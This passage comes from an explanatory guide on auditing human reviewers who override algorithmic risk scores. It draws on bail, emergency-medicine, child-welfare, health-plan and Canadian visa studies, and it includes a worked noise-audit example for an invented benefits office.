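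Finally, they build a new set of labels, using the reviewers' decision where the estimated agreement is high and the actual outcome everywhere else. They then train a new model on these labels.

The method can detect agreement among reviewers but not disagreement, because when the model fails to predict a decision, the reviewers may be inconsistent or may all be responding to something the caller said. It would therefore be a poor substitute for a noise audit. It recovers the reviewers' shared view of what the facts in the database mean, but not private information in the strict sense, because any decision the model can predict so confidently must follow from those facts.

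De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014. They tested the models on two outcomes they had not used in training, which were whether the investigator confirmed the allegation and whether the family received services. A model trained only on removals predicted these outcomes badly. One trained only on screeners' decisions predicted them much better but was much worse at predicting removals. Training on the mixed labels considerably improved precision (the share of the highest-scoring calls that had the outcome) for confirmed allegations and services, and the model remained about as good at predicting removals. The later version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, in *Management Science*, also reports better predictions than from training on outcomes or decisions alone.

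The check is less independent than it looks because the investigators who confirm allegations and the county staff who offer services may share the screeners' assumptions about which families are a concern. Data on confirmed allegations and service offers are also missing for every call that a screener dismissed.

Shared bias is the main danger, because the method assumes that reviewers who agree are right. To see how bad this could be, De-Arteaga and colleagues used real patients' vital signs to simulate 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. Since they had defined which patients needed priority, they could measure the chance that a model would rank a patient who needed it above one who did not. Guessing would give a chance of 0.5.

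| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes alone | Model trained on the mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable about most patients, but usually wrong about one group | 0.796 | 0.860 |
| Half of them deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them deny it to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them deny it to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method works when only some experts are prejudiced, or when all of them are but act on it only some of the time, because their decisions are then too unpredictable to count as agreement. It fails when all the experts discriminate in the same way every time, and a noise audit would also miss this discrimination.

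The researchers suggest comparing how often the old and new models select people from different groups. In the simulation, the gap between women and men changed far more under the universal prejudice than under the milder ones. At the hotline, the share of Black children among the highest-scoring calls barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison can't detect a bias already present in both the removals and the screeners' decisions. Somebody who knows the work also has to judge whether a large change reflects a bias or a correction.

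The calls came from the years before the hotline had a score. If an office copied the method using more recent records, some of the agreement would come from screeners following the tool, particularly where it marked an investigation as mandatory. A model trained on that agreement would be learning from the earlier tool's output as if it were human expertise.

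## Tests of overrides against outcomes

An office can learn whether its reviewers' overrides carry information only by comparing them with later outcomes. Economists have tested whether bail judges' decisions turned out better or worse than an algorithm's would have. Computer scientists and physicians have tested whether doctors can tell apart patients whom an algorithm cannot distinguish. The two questions can have different answers, because a reviewer may notice something useful in a few cases and still make worse decisions than the algorithm overall.

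### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Under the law there, judges should release most defendants before trial and consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or that the police will arrest them for a new offence. Angelova and colleagues call either event misconduct.

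Before each hearing, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from pretrial staff. The hearing takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. Judges generally decide from the report beforehand, so their work resembles that of a reviewer who reads a flagged file.

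The journal article developed from a working paper with the same title by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations. They overrode 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because they agree with its ranking of defendants by risk but want to release more or fewer people, or because they rank the defendants differently. Only a different ranking can show that the judge knows something the algorithm doesn't, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

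A fair test compares a judge with a rule that releases the same number of defendants, which sets aside level noise. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, the rule releases the 800 with the lowest risk scores. If 15% of the judge's 800 commit misconduct and 13% of the rule's 800 would have, the judge's ranking is worse, by two percentage points in the misconduct rate. A more lenient judge who released the 900 defendants with the lowest scores would override some recommendations to detain, but would exactly match the rule at that release rate.

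### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence in the city, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if freed, including those the rule would have released.

In the example, suppose the judge and the rule agree on releasing 700 defendants, and each would release another 100 whom the other would detain. Of the shared 700, 98 commit misconduct, and so do 22 of the judge's extra 100, so the judge's misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%. The judge detained the rule's extra 100, so how many would have committed misconduct if released is unknown. If none would have, the rule's rate is 98 out of 800, or 12%. If all would have, it is 198 out of 800, or 25%, so the judge could be better or worse than the rule. Under extreme assumptions like these, the share of judges in the real data who did worse than the algorithm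 could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

Random assignment narrows this range. Judges in the city work rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The outcomes of defendants released by a very lenient judge therefore show how the people other judges detain would have behaved. If one judge released everyone with a score below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the rate for a rule that released everyone below that cut-off, and it would apply to every other judge's caseload too.

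Where no judge released everybody, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated. For each cut-off, they plotted the share of low-scoring defendants that each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who released 90% of such a group saw a misconduct rate of 12.6%, and judges who released 95% saw 12.8%, the line would reach 13% at full release. Repeating this for many cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges used. If the court had released exactly the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8% of them would have committed misconduct. If it had released every defendant, the figure would have been 14.7%.

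These estimates assume that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. For low scores the extension is short, because at least one judge usually released everybody with those scores. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and then made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

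### Most judges did worse, and a minority did better

The working paper gives these main results:

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 points |
| Extra misconduct compared with the algorithm | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The abstract of the article by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90% and 10% figures and the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The more precise 69% and the 2.4 points come from the 2023 working paper.

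Random release means a lottery that frees the same share of defendants as the judge did. Defendants chosen by lottery resemble defendants in general, so their expected misconduct rate is 14.7% whatever the share. The rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, only 1.2 points higher, and the 14.7% has a standard error of one point. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. It is much more certain that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

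Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate per person released by releasing everybody. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13% of all defendants committed misconduct. Releasing everybody would have raised that share to nearly 15%. It would have kept about 1,950 more people a year out of jail, with slightly more offences and missed court dates.

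The gap between better and worse judges mostly reflected lasting differences in how well they decided whom to release, rather than luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and estimated the judge's performance in each. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.64 after adjustment for sampling error.

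Judges' performance had no clear relationship with their experience, gender, race, politics or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but with eight traits tested, one result that strong could easily occur by chance. Performance was also unrelated to how often a judge overrode the algorithm, so a manager could not have identified the better judges from override rates alone.

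Research that Angelova and colleagues cite shows a similar mixture in other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees, so the override rate did indicate quality in that setting. Most of doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

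Training all the judges towards the majority view would therefore teach the best tenth to decide like the other nine-tenths.

### How the better judges used private information

Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better judges did differently. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group the rest. The stronger group is therefore larger than the top 10%, and some of its members probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. But its overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

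Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts, and estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always decided as predicted. The two groups' predicted decisions performed nearly identically, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm's. The weaker group's predicted decisions accounted for only 0.7 of its 3.5 extra points.

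The rest of the difference came from decisions in which judges departed from their usual pattern. These departures reduced misconduct in the stronger group and increased it in the weaker group. This suggests that some judges depart from habit because they have noticed something relevant, while others are adding noise. In the Houston bail study, Manchanda and colleagues found a written explanation for every such departure they checked, but had no outcome data to show whether the departures were good decisions.

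This evidence is weaker than the evidence that judges differ in skill. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges by their misconduct rates, then used the same rates to show that the stronger group did better than its usual pattern would have. Some judges will have landed in that group by luck, which would make their departures from the pattern look better than they were.

The pretrial reports suggest what the judges were responding to. Judges in the weaker group were less likely than those in the stronger group to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was much use in predicting misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges. According to NBER's summary of the study,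 *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, while the stronger judges said they gave more weight to drug use and the ability to pay bail.

One result resembles occasion noise in live work. Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Another judge usually released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the release rate of judges in the weaker group fell by 5.6 percentage points before returning to normal. The rate in the stronger group barely changed. The standard error is 2.2 points for each group, so the difference between them is of borderline statistical significance.

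### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, ask a narrower question. Once somebody knows all the recorded facts about a case, does the reviewer's decision reveal anything more about the outcome? Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the data must overturn, is that it doesn't:

probability of the outcome, given the facts and the decision = probability of the outcome, given the facts alone

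If the null hypothesis is false, reviewers are responding to something that is related to the outcome but is not in the recorded facts. No algorithm trained on those facts could do the same, because it would have to treat cases with identical facts identically.

Their procedure, ExpertTest, works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded facts.
2. Count the errors in the reviewers' actual decisions on those cases.
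3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties by another coin toss.

If reviewers know nothing beyond the recorded facts, decisions shuffled within pairs of cases should be about as good as the real ones. If the real decisions are almost always better, the reviewers were telling the paired cases apart.

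Suppose the invented benefits office has six pairs of flagged claims, identical in income, payroll records and address, and later finds out which claimants were entitled to their money. The right decision is to override the flag if the claimant was entitled and uphold it otherwise.

| Pair | One claim | The other claim | Errors as decided | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | override, entitled | uphold, not entitled | 0 | 2 |
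| 2 | override, entitled | uphold, not entitled | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | override, entitled | uphold, not entitled | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | override, not entitled | uphold, entitled | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | uphold, entitled | uphold, not entitled | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | override, entitled | uphold, entitled | 1 | 1 |

Pairs 5 and 6 are uninformative because swapping the decisions would not change the number of errors. The two decisions are the same in pair 5, and pair 6 has two entitled claimants, one of whom is wrongly refused in either arrangement. Among the other four pairs, a swap would raise the number of errors in three and lower it in one.

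The reviewers made four errors. Tossing a coin for each of the four informative pairs has 16 equally likely outcomes, of which one gives two errors and four give four errors. Coin tosses would therefore do at least as well as the reviewers in 5 outcomes out of 16, or 31%, so the result is no evidence that the reviewers had private information. Settling the ties by coin toss as well would lower the figure to 19%. If the office had sixty pairs in the same proportions, so that a swap raised the errors in 30 and lowered them in 10, coin tosses would do as well only about once in 900 attempts.

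A swap leaves the total number of overrides unchanged, so ExpertTest, like the bail comparison, does not measure leniency. It tests only whether the overrides went to the right cases. For yes/no decisions, the result also does not depend on whether wrongly stopping a payment is worse than wrongly continuing one, because every informative swap either adds one mistake of each kind or removes one of each.

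### Physicians with more information and lower accuracy

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors also have the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

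Alur and colleagues treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had one. This table compares the physicians with rules that admit everybody above a given score:

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted |
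|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The number of correct decisions is a poor measure of the physicians' performance. The score easily beats them on it, but so does sending every patient home, which would have been correct for 58%. The physicians admitted nearly every patient so that they would miss very few adverse outcomes. The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. Cut-offs of 1 or 2 are more realistic alternatives, and they still admitted fewer patients than the physicians did while missing only slightly more adverse outcomes.

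ExpertTest nevertheless found that the physicians had information the score lacked. In 23 of 500 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the physicians admitted only one patient and only one had an adverse outcome, so swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 21 of those pairs. Coin tosses would produce a split that favourable about once in 30,000 attempts. With 1,000 pairs, the physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of 44 such pairs.

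Alur and colleagues use a simulation to show how a person can have information that an algorithm lacks and still be less accurate. In the simulation, an outcome depends on two clues and some randomness. The algorithm has only one clue but uses it perfectly. The expert has both but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and also makes random errors. The expert's average squared error is twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), yet ExpertTest detects the expert's extra information in 94 of 100 simulated datasets.

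Some of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm might likewise know useful facts about a few defendants but lose more by misjudging the others. The remedy would be to combine such a reviewer's opinion with the score instead of letting one replace the other.

Finding out which cases need the reviewer is harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical facts. Most groups had only a handful of members, too few to show where a physician's opinion helps. Grouping patients by score alone gave clearer results. At most scores, including those just around the cut-off of 2, the patients whom physicians admitted had more adverse outcomes than patients with the same score whom they sent home.

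### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. This holds for a weather forecast, but a decision to admit a patient may change what happens next. Suppose two identical patients have moderate bleeding. One is admitted and a specialist performs an urgent procedure, while the other is sent home and recovers without one. The procedure is recorded as an adverse outcome, so the physician appears to have told the patients apart, even if the choice of whom to admit was random.

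This problem is smaller at these hospitals because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure, and because a patient who goes home too early will often return. But the records include only returns to the same group of hospitals, so discharging a patient who later went elsewhere would count as correct. Some of the 21 pairs may reflect these effects rather than the physicians' knowledge.

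In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a job whose purpose is to change the outcome. Advisers at Georgia State University met students as part of a programme that used algorithmic warnings about who was at risk of dropping out. The advisers recorded which of 20 actions they took at each meeting, such as drawing up a degree plan. Schechtman and colleagues had usable data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They matched students on their characteristics, then tested whether each action was related to students' later grades or enrolment.

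They proved that data of this kind cannot, without further assumptions, establish that an adviser targeted help expertly. An action may be related to the outcome because it worked, because the adviser knew which students would do well or badly anyway, or both, and the data can be identical in all three cases. A positive result shows only that at least one of these explanations is true for some students.

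Five of the 20 actions passed the test, and three of those were associated with worse results. For example, students whom advisers asked to make an appointment were less likely to get high grades. The advice may have harmed them, but more likely the advisers had noticed students in trouble and helped them without fully solving the problem. An action can also be associated with good results without causing them. Students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term, perhaps because students who plan to come back are the ones who ask for one.

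The five actions made up 67% of everything the advisers did, and Schechtman and colleagues describe that share as plausibly expert. It is better treated as a generous upper estimate, because timetables could pass the test if only one in ten were well aimed, and all of them would then count. Schechtman and colleagues also matched students on facts known at enrolment, so an adviser who looked up last term's grades would appear to have private information, even though an algorithm could have looked them up too. The advisers' written notes are better evidence because they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and other details that no administrative record contained.

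The bail study has a similar problem. Judges in the stronger group were 13 percentage points more likely than those in the weaker group to order supervision before trial, and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release was skill at setting the conditions of release. That skill is useful to a court, but it is different from having private information about risk.

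A benefits office can test overrides more reliably if the outcome it uses is whether the claimant was entitled on the day of the decision, because an override can't change that.

### Disputes about which outcome to use

A test against outcomes can be no better than the outcome it uses. The bail study uses arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A judge who correctly foresaw a crime that the police never solved would get no credit. The algorithm's designers also built it to predict missed court dates and arrests, so comparing it with judges on those outcomes favors the algorithm.

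Judges may also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who detains potentially violent people but tolerates missed court dates could look unskilled on a measure that counts violent arrests and missed court dates equally. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

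A willingness to give up accuracy for fairness doesn't explain why some judges did badly. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the algorithm would have produced, and these judges also tended to be more accurate than the rest.

These checks work because the law in that city gives judges a single goal that the courts can measure. Sentencing judges have several goals at once, and Angelova and colleagues say their method would be hard to apply to sentencing. The benefits office would be somewhere in between. The rules determine who is entitled, but somebody still has to apply them to each file to establish the right answer. If that person is a colleague with the same training, the office will only measure agreement with one more reviewer.

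### What pooled results hide about individuals

ExpertTest pools all the physicians' decisions, so the 21 favourable pairs might reflect a skill that every physician had, or the skill of a few excellent physicians among many who were guessing. They might also reflect no skill at all, because Alur and colleagues matched patients on nine facts about their condition but not on hospital. If one of the three hospitals received sicker patients and admitted more of them, matching its patients with those from the other two would produce favourable pairs.

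Running the test separately for each reviewer would answer the question, but it needs many cases. Alur and colleagues simulated pairs in which every swap was informative. With 25 such pairs, the test usually detected an expert only if the expert was right at least 75% of the time, while with 150 pairs, 60% was enough. Few real pairs are informative, because reviewers seldom treat two similar cases differently. In the emergency departments, only 23 of 500 pairs were informative, and at that rate one physician would have to see more than 1,000 patients to produce 25. Rare overrides cause the same shortage, as Schechtman and colleagues found with rare kinds of advice.

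Loosening the definition of a match produces more pairs, but it can also produce false results. In another simulation, Alur and colleagues gave the reviewers no private information and paired all 500 cases, even when the two cases in a pair were only roughly alike. The test indicated expertise every time because the reviewers had responded to small differences in the recorded facts, which an algorithm could also have used.

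The bail study estimates how skill varies among judges, but Angelova and colleagues warn that the results for individual judges are generally too imprecise to grade them. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. With so few, chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. The researchers can therefore be much more confident that roughly one judge in ten beats the algorithm than about which judges do.

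Few other courts have produced comparable evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found that judges often override the scores but that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse. The share of useful reviewers in another office could be well above or below the 10% in this one city, particularly where reviewers have more than a short report to read.

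## How to run a noise audit on a review desk

Kahneman and colleagues describe a procedure for noise audits in an appendix to their 2021 book, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises it. The organisation sets up a team that includes experts on the work, a project manager and a senior sponsor responsible for the quality of the judgments. The experts write realistic cases. The team shows the cases to the organisation's leaders, invites objections and asks the leaders to promise in advance to accept the results. It also asks how much they expect the professionals to disagree, as the insurance company in the book did. The professionals judge all the cases separately but at the same time, for instance over half a day, then fill in a questionnaire about which facts mattered most to them.

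A session this short leaves no time for people to forget a case and judge it again, so it can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise. Nor does it test the influence of an algorithm. The invented benefits office could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Draw closed claims at random from last year's flags.
2. Freeze each file. Staff copy every document that the original reviewer could see, remove the decision and any notes about it, and save the system's output, including its score and explanation.
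3. Divide the reviewers at random into two groups. One group sees the output for half of the files, and the other group sees it for the other half.
4. Have the reviewers judge the files alone.
5. Several weeks later, put some of the files back into each reviewer's ordinary queue.
6. Ask for reasons only after the repeats, because explaining a decision would help reviewers to remember it.

With two groups, one judges each file with the system's output and the other judges it without, so nobody sees the same file both ways. Hiding the output is awkward in this office because reviewers see only flagged claims, so they know the system recommends stopping the payment. The office would have to add some unflagged claims during the audit and ask reviewers whether each payment should stop or continue. Reviewers then couldn't tell whether a file shown without the output had been flagged.

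Old files would look out of place in a live queue, so staff should change the names and dates, as Partridge and Eldridge did for the Second Circuit judges. They should also make sure that a decision on a planted file can't stop a real payment. The Uncertainty Project advises introducing the exercise as a "decision making study" and promising that nobody will see individual answers. An audit that repeats files has to link each reviewer's two decisions, but it can use a code number instead of a name.

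### How many cases, reviewers and repeats

Rare overrides make an audit less informative than its size suggests. If reviewers override 10% of flags, each will override only about six claims in a random sample of 60. If two reviewers would disagree on 10% of all flags, an audit of 60 claims would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Adding reviewers helps only up to a point, because a sample of 60 claims may contain too many or too few contentious ones. If reviewers override a tenth of the queue's flags half the time and always uphold the rest, two reviewers would disagree on an average of 5% of all flags.

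The margin of error on that 5% would be nearly four points with 60 claims and about two with 240, no matter how many reviewers took part.

An office with a dozen reviewers should include all of them, because one eccentric person can skew an audit of three. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of errors by clinical AI systems, used a group of similar size. All ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, giving 500 ratings, to measure how much clinicians agree on single decisions.

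Repeats need the most planning because a random selection will include few overrides. If 12 reviewers each receive 15 random repeats and override 10% of flags, only about 18 of the 180 repeated files will be ones the reviewer originally overrode. If reviewers fail to repeat 40% of their overrides, the margin of error on that figure is 23 percentage points with 18 files and about 10 with 100. Most of the repeats should therefore be files that the reviewer overrode the first time.

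The office can still work out the overall flip rate from these repeats. If nothing changes between the two rounds, a reviewer is as likely to switch from overriding to upholding as the reverse, so:

flip rate = 2 × override rate × share of overrides not repeated

If a reviewer overrides 10% of flags and fails to repeat 40% of those overrides, the flip rate is 2 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 8%. The audit should also return a few upheld files, to test the assumption behind the doubling and to keep reviewers from guessing that any familiar file is one they overrode.

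### A worked example

The benefits office now has 12 reviewers. In this invented audit, each judges 60 flagged claims, with the system's output shown for 30 and hidden for 30. Two months later, each judges 15 of the hidden-output claims again, still without the output. That makes 12 × 75 = 900 judgments. The office picks the repeats at random because overrides are fairly common in the sample, at 30% of flags when reviewers can't see the output.

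The sample contains 15 claims of each of four types:

| Type of claim | Two reviewers disagree, output hidden | Same reviewer changes the decision, output hidden | Two reviewers disagree, output shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips that are hard to read | 40% | 36% (16 of 45) | 36% |
| Self-employed with irregular income | 48% | 7% (3 of 45) | 44% |
| Small mismatch with payroll records | 44% | 33% (15 of 45) | 8% |
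| Employer's letter on file | 4% | 2% (1 of 45) | 2% |

Hard-to-read payslips make individual reviewers inconsistent. On a second reading, reviewers disagree with their own earlier decisions almost as often as they disagree with one another, so lasting differences between reviewers account for only about four of the 40 points of disagreement. Without the output, reviewers override 27% of these flags. If they overrode 27% at random, they would change 39% of their decisions on a second reading, which is close to the rate the office finds. The office can therefore learn very little about a claimant from an override of one of these flags.

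Reviewers disagree about **self-employed claimants**, but each reviewer is consistent. About 41 of the 48 points come from lasting differences between reviewers. The audit can't show who is right. The questionnaire may show whether some reviewers know more about small businesses or require less proof. Only the second is a matter for office policy.

On **small payroll mismatches**, reviewers agree only when they see the system's output. To find out whether the output improves their decisions or they just follow it, the office fully investigated these 15 claims before the audit and found that the system had wrongly flagged five. Six reviewers judged each claim in each condition. They correctly overrode the wrong flags in 17 of 30 judgments without the output, but in only 4 of 30 with it. They also stopped overriding correct flags, which they had done in 16 of 60 judgments without the output.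 Disagreement fell by four-fifths, but correct decisions rose only from 61 to 64 out of 90, so the reviewers were mostly following the system.

Reviewers agree on **claims with an employer's letter** whether or not they see the automated output, so they can't be copying it. Nearly all of them override the same three flags, and in each case the letter shows that the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name. They could still all be wrong if the letters were forged.

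Each flip rate comes from only 45 repeats, so the 36% rate has a margin of error of at least 14 points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from 7%, but not from 33%.

Choosing difficult claims is a good way to study disagreement, but the office also has to weight the results by each claim type's share of the real queue before it reports how noisy its reviewers are. Across the whole sample, reviewers who saw the output disagreed 23% of the time. But suppose claims with an employer's letter make up 60% of the real queue, payroll mismatches 20%, and the other two types 10% each. Weighted by those shares, disagreement is only 11%. If the audit had covered only unreadable payslips and irregular incomes, the figure would have been 40%.

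### Consistency tests at American health plans

Health plans in the United States already test their reviewers routinely. These nurses and physicians decide whether a treatment that a doctor has requested is medically necessary under the plan's written criteria, a job called utilisation management (UM). The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) accredits health plans, and its draft standard in *UM Accreditation 2026* requires an organisation to evaluate at least once a year how consistently its reviewers apply the criteria, and to act on any opportunity to improve.

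The organisation may use hypothetical cases or a sample of real files. For real files, it can check 5% of its decisions or 50 decisions, whichever is fewer, so a plan with 50 reviewers might check one file from each. It can also use another statistically valid method or NCQA's "8/30" method. *An Explanation of the “8 and 30” File Sampling Procedure* (Valente, 2001) describes the "8/30" method as a tool for accreditation visits. The draft sets no minimum level of agreement.

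*Interrater Reliability*, a policy of the health plan MCHP, applies the 8/30 method by drawing eight random files for each reviewer and scoring them on a form, with a 90% threshold. Eight files are too few to reveal much. If a colleague would dispute 10% of a reviewer's decisions, there is a 43% chance that the eight files will include none of the disputed ones.

Other plans test their reviewers. MedStar Family Choice's *Inter-Rater Reliability/UM Decision Making* (2007), last revised in July 2026, gives reviewers four to six weeks' notice of a 25-question test. The goal is 85%, and anyone who scores lower can retake the test twice. Staff then receive the correct answers and the reasons for them. Nebraska Blue's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) sets a goal of 90% in its annual audits, or 85% for staff in their first year.

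An examination with an answer key is useful for measuring whether reviewers know the criteria, but it is not a noise audit. Two reviewers who each score 90% on yes/no questions could agree on every answer or disagree on a fifth of them. Giving reviewers notice of the examination and letting them retake it also removes some of the inconsistency that a noise audit is meant to find. The definition in *Inter Rater Reliability Assessment*, a review firm's policy, is closer to a noise audit because it involves comparing the decisions of two or more reviewers.

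L.A. Care's public board papers (2025) include its reviewers' scores on test scenarios. The plan gave reviewers three attempts to reach 90%. In October 2023, eight physicians who review hospital stays averaged 93.75% and 45 nurses averaged 94.28%. In November 2024, 13 physicians averaged 99.27% and 42 nurses averaged 96.4%.

The outpatient results show how retakes can inflate an average. L.A. Care reports averages of 98.14% for ten physicians and 100% for 30 nurses, but it also reports that 5% of participants, or two people, scored between 65% and 80%. The nurses' perfect average implies that both were physicians, in which case the physicians could not have averaged more than 94.5%. The published averages probably leave out failed attempts. No American health plan appears to have published how often two of its reviewers, working separately on the same real file, reach different decisions.

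### Canada's blind check of visa approvals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) comes closer to hiding an algorithm's output. Since 2018 it has used a model to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. The model approves eligibility in the simplest cases, and an officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. IRCC instructs officers not to reconsider eligibility in ordinary work unless they come across information that affects it.

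*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), which draws on interviews with public servants, reports that the department sends 10% of the applications approved by the model to officers for a full review every day. The officers don't know that the model has approved these applications. From the start of the pilot until 19 February 2020, the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time.

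The model had approved every application in this sample, so 99% agreement means officers found about 1% of the applicants ineligible. By Fischman's limits, two officers would disagree on at most about 2% of these applications. That is reassuring about the easiest cases. But officers who rejected a random 1% would also produce 99% agreement, so that figure doesn't show whether the rejections reflected anything in the files. The department could find out by sending each sampled application to two officers. The check also doesn't cover the more complex applications, which officers decide without a recommendation from the model.

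IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) confirms that the department redirects some approved applications for full human review, but doesn't give the percentage or the results. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that Canada now also automates eligibility approvals for other routine applications, including some from spouses and workers. For work permits, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes continuing checks on whether officers reach the same approvals as the tools, but that description doesn't include an agreement rate.

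Immigration New Zealand's *Automating approvals of work visa applications* (2022) describes planned quality checks on a random 2% of work visa activities, and on all the work of new staff until they are competent. These checks could supply data for a noise audit if the checker decided each case before seeing the first officer's decision.

### What to do about high noise

Joint reviews followed by discussion are supported by the best evidence, a randomised trial among food safety inspectors in King County, Washington. The law professor Daniel Ho ran it with Becky Elias, a manager at the county's health department. For 16 weeks, a random half of the inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two inspectors in each pair scored health code violations separately, and disagreed nearly 60% of the time about identical conditions. The department used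 these disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions, where inspectors discussed photographs and difficult parts of the code.

Inspectors in the trial then recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group on their ordinary visits. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so differences between inspectors shrank. The trial can't separate the effect of working in pairs from the effect of the training. It also doesn't show that the extra citations were correct, because inspectors may have become more alike by becoming stricter. In the benefits office, this remedy would best suit the self-employed claims, where reviewers hold settled but different views. They should discuss their evidence before anyone chooses one view as policy, in case the minority knows something useful.

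The evidence for clearer criteria is weaker. *Fudging the Nudge* links inconsistent inspections to overly complex rules. It cites John and Valerie Braithwaite, who found this problem in nursing home inspections and argued that simpler criteria encourage inspectors to deliberate. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to make grant reviews only incrementally more reliable, and their study didn't test either change. A clearer rule about irregular income could settle a disagreement over standards, but it wouldn't help reviewers read a blurred payslip, so the office should ask the claimant for a better copy.

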